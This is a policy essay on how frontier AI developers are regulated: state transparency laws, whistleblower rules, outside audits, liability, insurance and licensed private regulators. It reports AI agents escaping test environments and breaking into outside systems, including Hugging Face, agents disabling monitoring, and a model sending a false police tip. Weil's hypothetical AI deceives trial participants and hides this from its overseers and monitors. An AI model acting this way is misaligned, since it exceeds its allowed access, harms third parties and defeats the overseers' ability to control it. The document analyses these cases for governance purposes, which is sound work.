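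The protection is still narrow. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although an earlier draft covered employees in general. A programmer on another team would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not warnings about a legal danger. The new section doesn't protect contractors, since they are not employees. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, because the report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company.

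Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower section and also amended its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, a strange omission for a law that relies so heavily on what companies report about themselves.

### How to audit a frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for outside audits. Under this plan, an auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and judges its systems and practices against outside standards. Both tasks require access to information the company does not publish.

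The auditor would examine the whole company, not just a model, because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases, or let someone steal one. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The California and New York laws don't cover social harms of this kind.

Audits vary widely in how much they prove, so the paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, the auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. An auditor at the top level could rule out serious deception. For example, an auditor at a low level might accept the company's word that the tested model is the one its customers use, while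 an auditor at the top level would have to verify this independently.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. They don't think anyone can carry out the top two levels yet. As of December 2025, they counted a review of an Anthropic risk report by the non-profit evaluator METR among the first audits to reach even the lowest level.

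The biggest practical obstacle to outside audits is access, because most outside evaluators can use a model only as an ordinary customer would. A proper auditor might need to examine the model's inner workings, read records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, read minutes of safety decisions, and interview staff. Companies reasonably worry about leaks. Financial auditors face the same problem, and similar solutions could work for AI, such as letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive files, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

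Audit results could also become misleading within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional in-depth reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or accident.

Keeping auditors independent is the harder problem. Auditors missed or tolerated a huge accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company that later collapsed, and the paper warns about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in that position because there are so few frontier developers. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between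 audit firms and AI companies. It also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

The paper argues for private auditors under public supervision rather than government auditors, because governments struggle to hire experts and adapt slowly. Some of its authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the paper openly discusses the costs of auditing, and it notes that the Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer do too much of its own certification.

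Illinois has adopted some of these ideas. The auditor must have relevant expertise and see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the audited company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these requirements as a move from transparency to outside verification.

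The audit requirement is modest, however. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license auditors or limit how long a company can keep the same one. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and publication, but need not test a model. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore get a good report. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy. Still, Illinois's House passed the bill by 110 votes to none, which suggests that compulsory audits are politically much easier than licences. Six companies promised to hire auditors under the White House accord, and those auditors should start sooner, but without even these legal safeguards.

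### Would the law have required a report?

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are a good test of the rules on incidents. In September the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

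In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up in spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

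SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

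Judging by the facts Anthropic published, SB 53 probably did not require the company to report any of these cases. The false tip injured nobody. It may have misled the police, but the definition concerns models that deceive their own developer. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may also fall below the law's computing threshold. The four break-ins were more serious, but they caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

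The laws in New York and Illinois would not have changed this, because they use the same definition. Their shorter deadlines would not have helped the police much either. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened, and much of the problem in Philadelphia was that Anthropic took so long to notice.

OpenAI's July break-in is a harder case because its models escaped from a test environment. Whether SB 53 required a report depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both questions could take longer to settle than the 15 days the law allows for reporting.

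Legislators had a reason to keep the definition narrow. Officials who receive too many reports may miss the important ones, so Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. That advice makes sense for a system that takes reports from thousands of hospitals, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a duty to report every case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission would probably produce a manageable number of reports. The duty would also cover near misses, which Brundage and colleagues, drawing on aviation and other dangerous industries, describe as frequent early warnings of worse failures.

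A wider duty to report incidents would still depend on companies looking for them and admitting to them. Even where reporting is compulsory, as with some bad reactions to vaccines, there is evidence that many people don't comply. A developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report than a careful one, and may look safer. Aviation regulators reduce the temptation to hide mistakes by accepting some reports in confidence and offering limited protection from punishment. AI regulators could do the same for minor incidents.

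### Routine reports to the federal government

Officials learn about a danger from incident reports only after something has gone wrong. The reporting rule that the federal government abandoned would have given them test results and security details regularly, and Winter and Bullock think complying would have taken no more than an occasional email.

That is a very small burden for an early warning. The state laws replace only part of the federal rule, because the confidential reports they require summarize the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and California lets the developer set its own reasonable schedule. But the federal rule would have been useful only if the underfunded Bureau of Industry and Security had people who could interpret the results.

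The Illinois law lets a developer hire any auditor that meets the general requirements. The licensed assessors in Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act would deal with this weakness.

### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Disclosure makes a company safer only if somebody reacts to the information and the company cares about the reaction. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which companies improve their safety practices because customers and the public can see which ones lag behind. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that without audits, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, so the careful company gets little reward for its care.

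Market pressure should work best for risks that customers bear themselves. A bank choosing a model cares whether it will leak the bank's data or delete its files, and will pay more for a reliable one. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since most victims would be other people. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that the state laws are mainly about, and the fines are too small to make up for it.

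There is some direct evidence that outside scrutiny changes developers' conduct. When the British and American government institutes tested models before release, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But the testers had special access and spoke to the developers privately, so this is better evidence that inspection works than that publication does. The developers had also agreed to the tests, so they may have been unusually willing to listen to the testers.

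There is much less evidence on publication. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Companies averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects in use. These scores show how much companies left undisclosed before the state laws, but not whether disclosing more would make anyone safer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 foundational but limited, and questions whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk.

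The effect of SB 53 itself will be hard to measure. Most leading developers had published frameworks before the law took effect, as the legislature acknowledged, and nearly all of them do business in California, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that the first report could be empty, even though AI models broke into several real computer systems in 2026.

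## Liability and insurance

A lawsuit can address harm that nobody foresaw, while reporting laws cover only the kinds of incident that legislators defined in advance. In November 2026, California used two general laws that were not written for AI to sue OpenAI over a break-in that SB 53 may not have required the company to report.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It can take the place of rules because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them and can work out how. Suppose an AI agent that handles payments has a 10% chance each year of making an error that costs other people $50 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year. A monitoring system that cuts the chance to 4% would reduce that by $3 million. If the system costs $1 million a year, a developer that has to pay for the errors will buy it, even if regulators don't know it exists. If it costs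 $4 million a year, the developer will decline, and the public has little reason to object, because the system would cost more than the harm it prevented.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused harm. Strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts can also award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter.

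Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to buy the $1 million system, provided that a court applying negligence would consider it part of reasonable care. The two rules differ more when nobody has invented the system yet. The legal scholar Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence requires only well-established precautions, so a developer gains little by finding better ones. Under strict liability, the developer saves money with every accident it prevents. Courts would also not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that few judges understand.

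In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it accounts better for benefits to other people. Suppose a developer gives away a model that helps thousands of hospitals and a few fraudsters. Strict liability could make the developer pay for the frauds, although the hospitals pay it nothing, so it might decide not to release the model. Weil would address this by subsidising useful kinds of AI development rather than excusing developers from paying for harm.

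### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than the government does. Frontier developers clearly know more about their models, which is a good argument for liability for ordinary dangers such as the payment errors. The argument is weaker for a dangerous ability that the developer hasn't discovered, since the company can't weigh a risk it doesn't know about. Weil adds that a jury has one advantage over a regulator because it decides after a system has failed, when the failure has provided new evidence of how dangerous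 the system was.

A company that can't pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. This is the most serious problem with using liability to regulate frontier AI, because the worst disasters could cost more than any developer owns.

A company may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can prove that it caused the harm. If terrorists made a biological weapon with help from several AI models and a library of textbooks, victims would struggle to show which source had mattered. Some harm is also too indirect for any court to make the company pay. In Weil's example, Meta causes such harm by publishing a model's weights. Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and releasing a harmful system.

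Even victims who know whom to sue need experts to explain what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organisations, and that some of these experts probably still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also depend on developers for access to models. He would therefore let a jury find a developer negligent without expert evidence if its model had plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Many states already have a similar rule for defective products.

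The cost of running each system matters less for frontier AI. Courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike, so liability is usually cheaper when there are many companies and few accidents. But there are few frontier developers, so a reporting rule would cost very little, while a single lawsuit over a model's behavior could occupy teams of lawyers and engineers for years.

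By these tests, liability is the better tool for harms that are fairly small, easy to trace and familiar to the developer, and regulation is better for catastrophes. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that neither tool is necessarily better overall and that societies generally do best to use both. Regulators lack perfect information, and companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

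### When a company can't pay

Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion, and its models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the measure | $1 billion | $50 million |
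| Expected yearly loss with the measure | $500 million | $25 million |
| Yearly saving from the measure | $500 million | $25 million |
| Saving minus the cost of the measure | $300 million gain | $175 million loss |

The measure is worth much more to society than the $200 million it costs, but the developer declines it. It halves the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, so the developer would need at least $400 billion to lose before the expected savings covered the cost.

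Larger damages wouldn't help, since damages of $50 billion would already take everything the developer has. A negligence rule would help slightly. If a court accepted the measure as reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing after a disaster. The measure would then save it the full $50 million a year, which is still only a quarter of what the measure costs.

The problem disappears for smaller accidents. If the same measure halved a 2% yearly chance of an accident costing $40 billion, it would save the developer $400 million a year, the same amount it would save society, so the developer would pay for it.

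Real developers differ greatly in how much they could pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether they could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions. Each would therefore also have enough to lose to make the measure in the table worth buying. Trout thought such a bill could bankrupt several of the startups, though their finances were changing so fast that his figures were soon out of date.

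He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because both are in a race that they believe could decide the future of humanity. If he is right, the calculation in the table overstates the effect of liability, since it assumes that executives respond to expected losses.

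Ramakrishnan describes a further danger, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a company with $50 billion learns that it has caused $60 billion of harm. If the victims win in court, its owners will have nothing left. Before the case ends, the company could rush out a poorly tested model that is equally likely to earn $30 billion or to cause another $40 billion of harm. If the gamble succeeds, the company has $80 billion, pays the victims and keeps $20 billion. If it fails, the owners have nothing, but they are no worse off than if they had not gambled and the victims had won. On average, the gamble gains the owners $10 billion and costs society $5 billion. A company that owed its victims nothing would turn it down, because its owners would bear the whole loss.

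### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that a court can't collect a trillion dollars from a bankrupt company, or from anyone if the disaster has destroyed the legal system. He would charge developers for the risk earlier, through punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents that the company can afford to pay for but that could easily have been far worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But a system that would do this might have done something much worse. If a jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected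 harm was $2 billion. Weil would award each participant an extra $20 million, for a total of $2 billion.

Existing law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they grant punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of ordinary compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the example. Weil believes state courts can change these doctrines, but he would prefer legislatures to do it, because developers will change their behaviour only if they know the rule in advance.

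The jury's estimate of the risk is a bigger problem. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the bill would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and nobody knows how to measure such small probabilities well. Weil replies that every attempt to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong. That is true, but a regulator can often tell that a precaution is sensible without a precise figure, while a jury using Weil's method would need one.

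The method also depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a risk of $2 billion. Courts would have to multiply the award by ten to correct this, and some developers would again be unable to pay $20 billion. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if disasters are likely to come without warning, and that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

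The third part of Weil's proposal is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models become more dangerous. A developer could release a system only if it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover, or persuaded investors to put up enough money to do without insurance. Weil calls this a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. In practice it would resemble a licence, except that an insurer with its own money at risk would make the decision.

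Even Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, would leave some work to regulators. He thinks some security rules may be justified because developers may be unable to defend their models against foreign governments' hackers. He also suggests the government may need to regulate the publication of model weights directly, and acknowledges that American liability law does little about developers abroad.

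### Insurers as regulators

Insurers have sometimes made whole industries safer. Trout notes that car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for mandatory airbags. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and base premiums on what they find. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that ignores its safety standards.

But insurance can make people less careful because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. One study that Trout cites found strong evidence of it among drivers. Insurers may also help a customer avoid lawsuits without making anyone safer. Another study found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did less to make workplaces fair.

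Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer does enough to outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers tend to make the most effort in these circumstances:

- they cover a few large companies, which they can afford to study closely;
- a single claim could be so large that they can't wait and learn from accidents;
- the insurer specialises in the industry, or is a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it;
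- liability is clear and strict, so that preventing accidents saves more money than fighting lawsuits.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. There are only a few large developers, and Trout thinks they have several reasons to take too little care: they are racing for customers, much of the benefit of their safety research would go to rivals, and their founders are unusually optimistic. An insurer with no stake in the race might judge the risks more soberly.

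The law is much less suitable for insurance. Courts have only begun to decide when developers are liable, and insurers can't easily price a risk whose legal consequences are unknown. They are also better at pricing dangers they can describe than ones nobody has thought of. The wider insurance market offers little help, because standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe, even though existing policies probably cover most small accidents that AI causes.

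Insurers can also pay only a limited amount. Suppose the developer in the table bought $20 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion. The $200 million safety measure would save the insurer only $10 million a year in expected claims, so the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Together, the insurer and the developer would save $35 million a year. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, and a single disaster of the size in the example would use up nearly all of it.

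Insurers could therefore regulate accidents costing billions of dollars much better than accidents costing a trillion. They would still reduce the risk of the larger accidents if the same precautions prevented both kinds, which Trout expects to be partly true. For example, good monitoring of AI agents might stop both a modest theft and a much more destructive attack.

Trout doesn't expect a good insurance market to develop by itself, because overconfident companies tend to buy too little cover. He proposes a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks and a few major developers. They would not be allowed to rely on captives, which are insurers that companies set up to cover themselves. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual. Each member would then have a reason to object to reckless behaviour, because it would help pay for the others' disasters. American nuclear operators created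 such a mutual, but only after the Three Mile Island accident and once they had to pay premiums in advance.

A mutual has a weakness, because the developers would own the body meant to restrain them. If they all wanted to move quickly, they could agree on lenient standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund his research.

Trout and Weil disagree about how much developers should owe. Trout has argued for strict but limited liability for certain catastrophes, along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear operators to buy insurance and capped what they would owe after an accident. Weil rejects a cap for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system safe at any level of ability, so developers should bear as much of the remaining risk as possible. A cap makes liability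 easier to insure, but it also leads a developer to ignore any harm above the amount it could owe.

### Would developers stop looking for danger?

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of private injury, was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought these abilities were appearing, and he also saw a serious flaw in relying on liability, which discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models.

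Liability can discourage AI companies from investigating the dangers of their own models. If a safety team suspects that a new model could help someone make a poison, and a thorough test confirms it, a jury may later conclude from the result that the company knew of the danger and should have held the model back. If the team never runs the test, victims will have a harder time proving negligence. Strict liability wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid investigating, because a company that traces a mysterious accident to its own model may prompt a lawsuit that nobody would otherwise have thought to bring.

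Ramakrishnan argues that any duty to compensate victims will have some effect of this kind. This is also true in other industries, but he finds it especially worrying in AI because the companies hold so much of the expertise and everyone else relies on them to discover the risks. Experience with computer security supports him. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff which found that cyber insurers help clients reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information, even though this makes further harm more likely.

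Liability can also encourage companies to investigate. A developer can't prevent accidents it doesn't understand, and under strict liability it has to pay for them whether or not it knew of the danger. Lawsuits can also expose hidden research, as they did with tobacco. Whether liability encourages or discourages investigation overall probably depends on what the company expects to find. It has good reason to run a test that might reveal a cheap repair. It has much less reason to run one that might force it to delay a valuable model, particularly if victims could never trace the harm or the company could never pay for it, even though the public most needs the test in those cases.

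Ramakrishnan considers several ways for legislatures to correct the incentive:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, the directors and senior managers of a company that hadn't hired such experts would have to pay out of their own pockets.
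- Companies and their leaders would face similar penalties if a comparable developer had used a precaution that might have prevented the catastrophe and they had not.

Personal liability could partly address the problem of bankruptcy. A manager can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster either, but the fear of losing her house and savings may influence her more than a threat to the company's balance sheet. The rule about other developers' precautions would also make it riskier to take fewer precautions than a careful rival.

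Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, because they still rely on a lawsuit after the harm. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent people the power to check their work beforehand. Those people could be government officials or private experts, so his argument supports compulsory testing and inspection, but not necessarily a licence. The Illinois audits are a step in this direction, but the auditors don't have to test the models.

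### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. It found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or applications.

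This was a near miss in Weil's sense, since the damage was limited but the same abilities could have done much more harm elsewhere. Hugging Face might have struggled to win compensation under ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's database, damaging nothing but forcing the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat. He concludes that tort law currently offers the owner no remedy, and he wants courts to create one. Product liability would be little use either, because it does not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

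A state can also investigate and sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. In its complaint, the state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to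 test models it knew were dangerous.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. California argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them. This is a legal version of the economic argument about externalities. The claim also avoids some of the difficulties a single victim would face, because the state is suing over a danger to the public and doesn't have to rely on Hugging Face's losses.

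OpenAI's spokesman said that California's suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical reports and would continue to work with the attorney general. The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

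If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It could also make the company return improperly obtained money and give up profits from the practices, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000, but counting one violation per misled customer would raise that to $2.5 billion each if a million customers had been misled.

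A court order could matter more than damages. A judge might, for example, require OpenAI to isolate its tests better and monitor them constantly. That would be a binding safety standard, but it would be written by a judge and apply to only one company. Anthropic, which has disclosed four break-ins by its own models, could continue to run its tests as before, though it might choose to change them. A regulator could impose the same standard on every frontier developer at once.

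The case also offers some evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, and Bonta's complaint cites the company's own publications as evidence against it, including a report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that disclosure increases their legal risk. But OpenAI gave the higher figure to state investigators, so legal pressure did reveal more than 50 other incidents. California still accuses the company of stonewalling, saying it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. This suggests that an investigation after an accident is a poor substitute for regular access beforehand.

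Other lawsuits may do more to settle when a developer owes damages. According to Boone, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused to users and others. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's suit includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. Those cases involve identifiable victims and a product already on sale, so courts can apply familiar law to them more easily than to an experiment that escaped.

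## Private regulators licensed by government

Ramakrishnan wanted independent people to check developers' work before an accident, but left open whether they should be officials or private experts. Several proposals use both. The government sets a goal, such as models that can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, and licenses private bodies to achieve it. These bodies write the detailed rules, check whether developers follow them and compete for the developers' business.

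### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, gives the fullest account of the idea, which they first published in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), before ChatGPT was released. Hadfield works at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that the private regulators would oversee.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn a word like "safe" into a test, and therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies. But voters have no control over those bodies, and most of the engineers on their committees work for companies that will use the standards. The public also can't easily read the standards. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to see the fourteen AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by the summer of 2022, and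 had to agree not to share them.

Under their proposal, elected governments would choose the goals and private companies would work out how to reach them. A market for testing whether models could help make biological weapons would work like this:

1. The government sets a goal, such as high confidence that skilled attackers can't get a model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. It also sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
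2. Testing companies apply for licences, and a government expert group judges whether their methods meet the goal.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays its fees. It can switch to another one later.
4. The testing company tries to make the model help with a weapon. If it succeeds, it can require the developer to fix the problem, and the government may also let it collect fines.
5. The expert group keeps reviewing the testing companies. It can suspend or revoke the licence of one whose work is poor, or attach conditions to it.

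The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would have to meet the government's goal to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would attract investors and engineers to testing AI, as it has to building it. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries with different goals, so a developer might meet all those countries' goals through one regulator.

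The plan works best when the government can measure the result. If it licensed private regulators for self-driving cars, it could count the accidents involving each regulator's clients. It couldn't judge a regulator that tests AI for bioweapons risks this way, because a year without an attack may only mean that nobody tried. The expert group would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much the same skill as running the tests.

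### Ball's bargain

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to choose a private regulator. Ball, who drew heavily on their work, would make this optional and give participating developers protection from certain lawsuits.

A government commission would license the private regulators. In a federal version, its members might include the heads of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office, along with people appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would judge whether applicants were technically competent and independent of the industry, but it would have no broad power to make rules. Ball wants to keep its job narrow to guard against political interference and gradual growth in its powers.

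Each private regulator would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Ball doesn't say who would pay, but he expects the regulators to compete on cost, which implies that developers would be their customers. A certified developer could not be sued under tort law for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its regulator withdrew the certificate.

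Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with the telephone and electricity networks. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with a computer. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so a developer that had to pay for every misuse would in effect be insuring all human activity.

The comparison with a telephone is imperfect because an AI agent can do much of a criminal's work, not just carry his voice. At least if it hasn't published the weights, the developer can also watch for suspicious use and train the model to refuse. But Ball points out that many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. That supports his bargain, in which developers get protection only if they accept oversight, more than it supports protecting every developer.

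The scheme's weakness is that it is optional, so a developer can stay out if it cares little about safety or thinks courts are unlikely to hold it responsible for its customers' crimes. The stricter liability that Weil wants would make Ball's scheme more attractive to developers, because the protection is worth more when the threat of lawsuits is greater. Ball sees an advantage in letting developers refuse, because the private regulators would have to prove themselves better than the existing system. Under a compulsory scheme, developers would have no way out if all the private regulators became slow and expensive.

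### A fraud committed with a certified model

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's AI agent to steal $20,000 from each of 2,000 small businesses, or $40 million in total. The police recover $4 million, and the criminal has spent the rest.

If the developer had not been certified, the businesses could have sued it for negligence over the missing $36 million. If they had a 25% chance of winning the full amount, the developer's expected payment would be $9 million. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half the money awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. The businesses could therefore expect to receive about $4.5 million.

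Because the developer is certified, it owes the businesses nothing unless it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball's outline doesn't require the private regulator to pay them either, so the businesses and their insurers bear the whole $36 million.

On average, the bargain costs the victims of each such fraud $4.5 million, an eighth of their loss. Businesses as a group would still be better off if certification reduced the number of these frauds by more than an eighth. A private regulator that insisted on good monitoring might well achieve that reduction, but it would do little for the 2,000 businesses that had lost their money. A legislature could add a compensation fund, like the federal one for people injured by vaccines, which Ball says passes on an estimated 85% of its money to victims. He mentions the vaccine fund as an alternative to lawsuits but doesn't propose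 a similar fund for AI.

The bargain also spares the developer the $9 million it would have expected to pay, which removes one reason to prevent the next fraud. That incentive must come instead from the risk of losing its certificate, so the public depends on the private regulator being willing to withdraw it.

Ball suggests ways to limit the protection. It could apply only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage, though it would then still cover this fraud. Or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims try to prove otherwise.

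The protection would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, because Ball would keep developers liable when a model escapes during their own use of it. He would also leave consumer protection laws and other statutes in place.

### Shopping for the easiest regulator

The main objection to both schemes is that developers will choose the private regulator that requires the least. Suppose a strict regulator's requirements cost a developer $6 million a year and a lenient one's cost $1 million. Both certificates give the same legal protection, so the developer saves $5 million a year by choosing the lenient regulator.

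Ball's proposal would make it risky for a developer to choose a lax regulator. If the commission found that a private regulator had ignored violations, it could revoke the regulator's licence, and every developer certified by that regulator would lose its protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator whose other clients looked reckless.

Whether this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. If losing protection would cost the developer $50 million in lawsuits before it could get a new certificate, choosing the lenient regulator loses money on average only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 10%. If the commission has few staff and the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the developer still gains $4 million a year.

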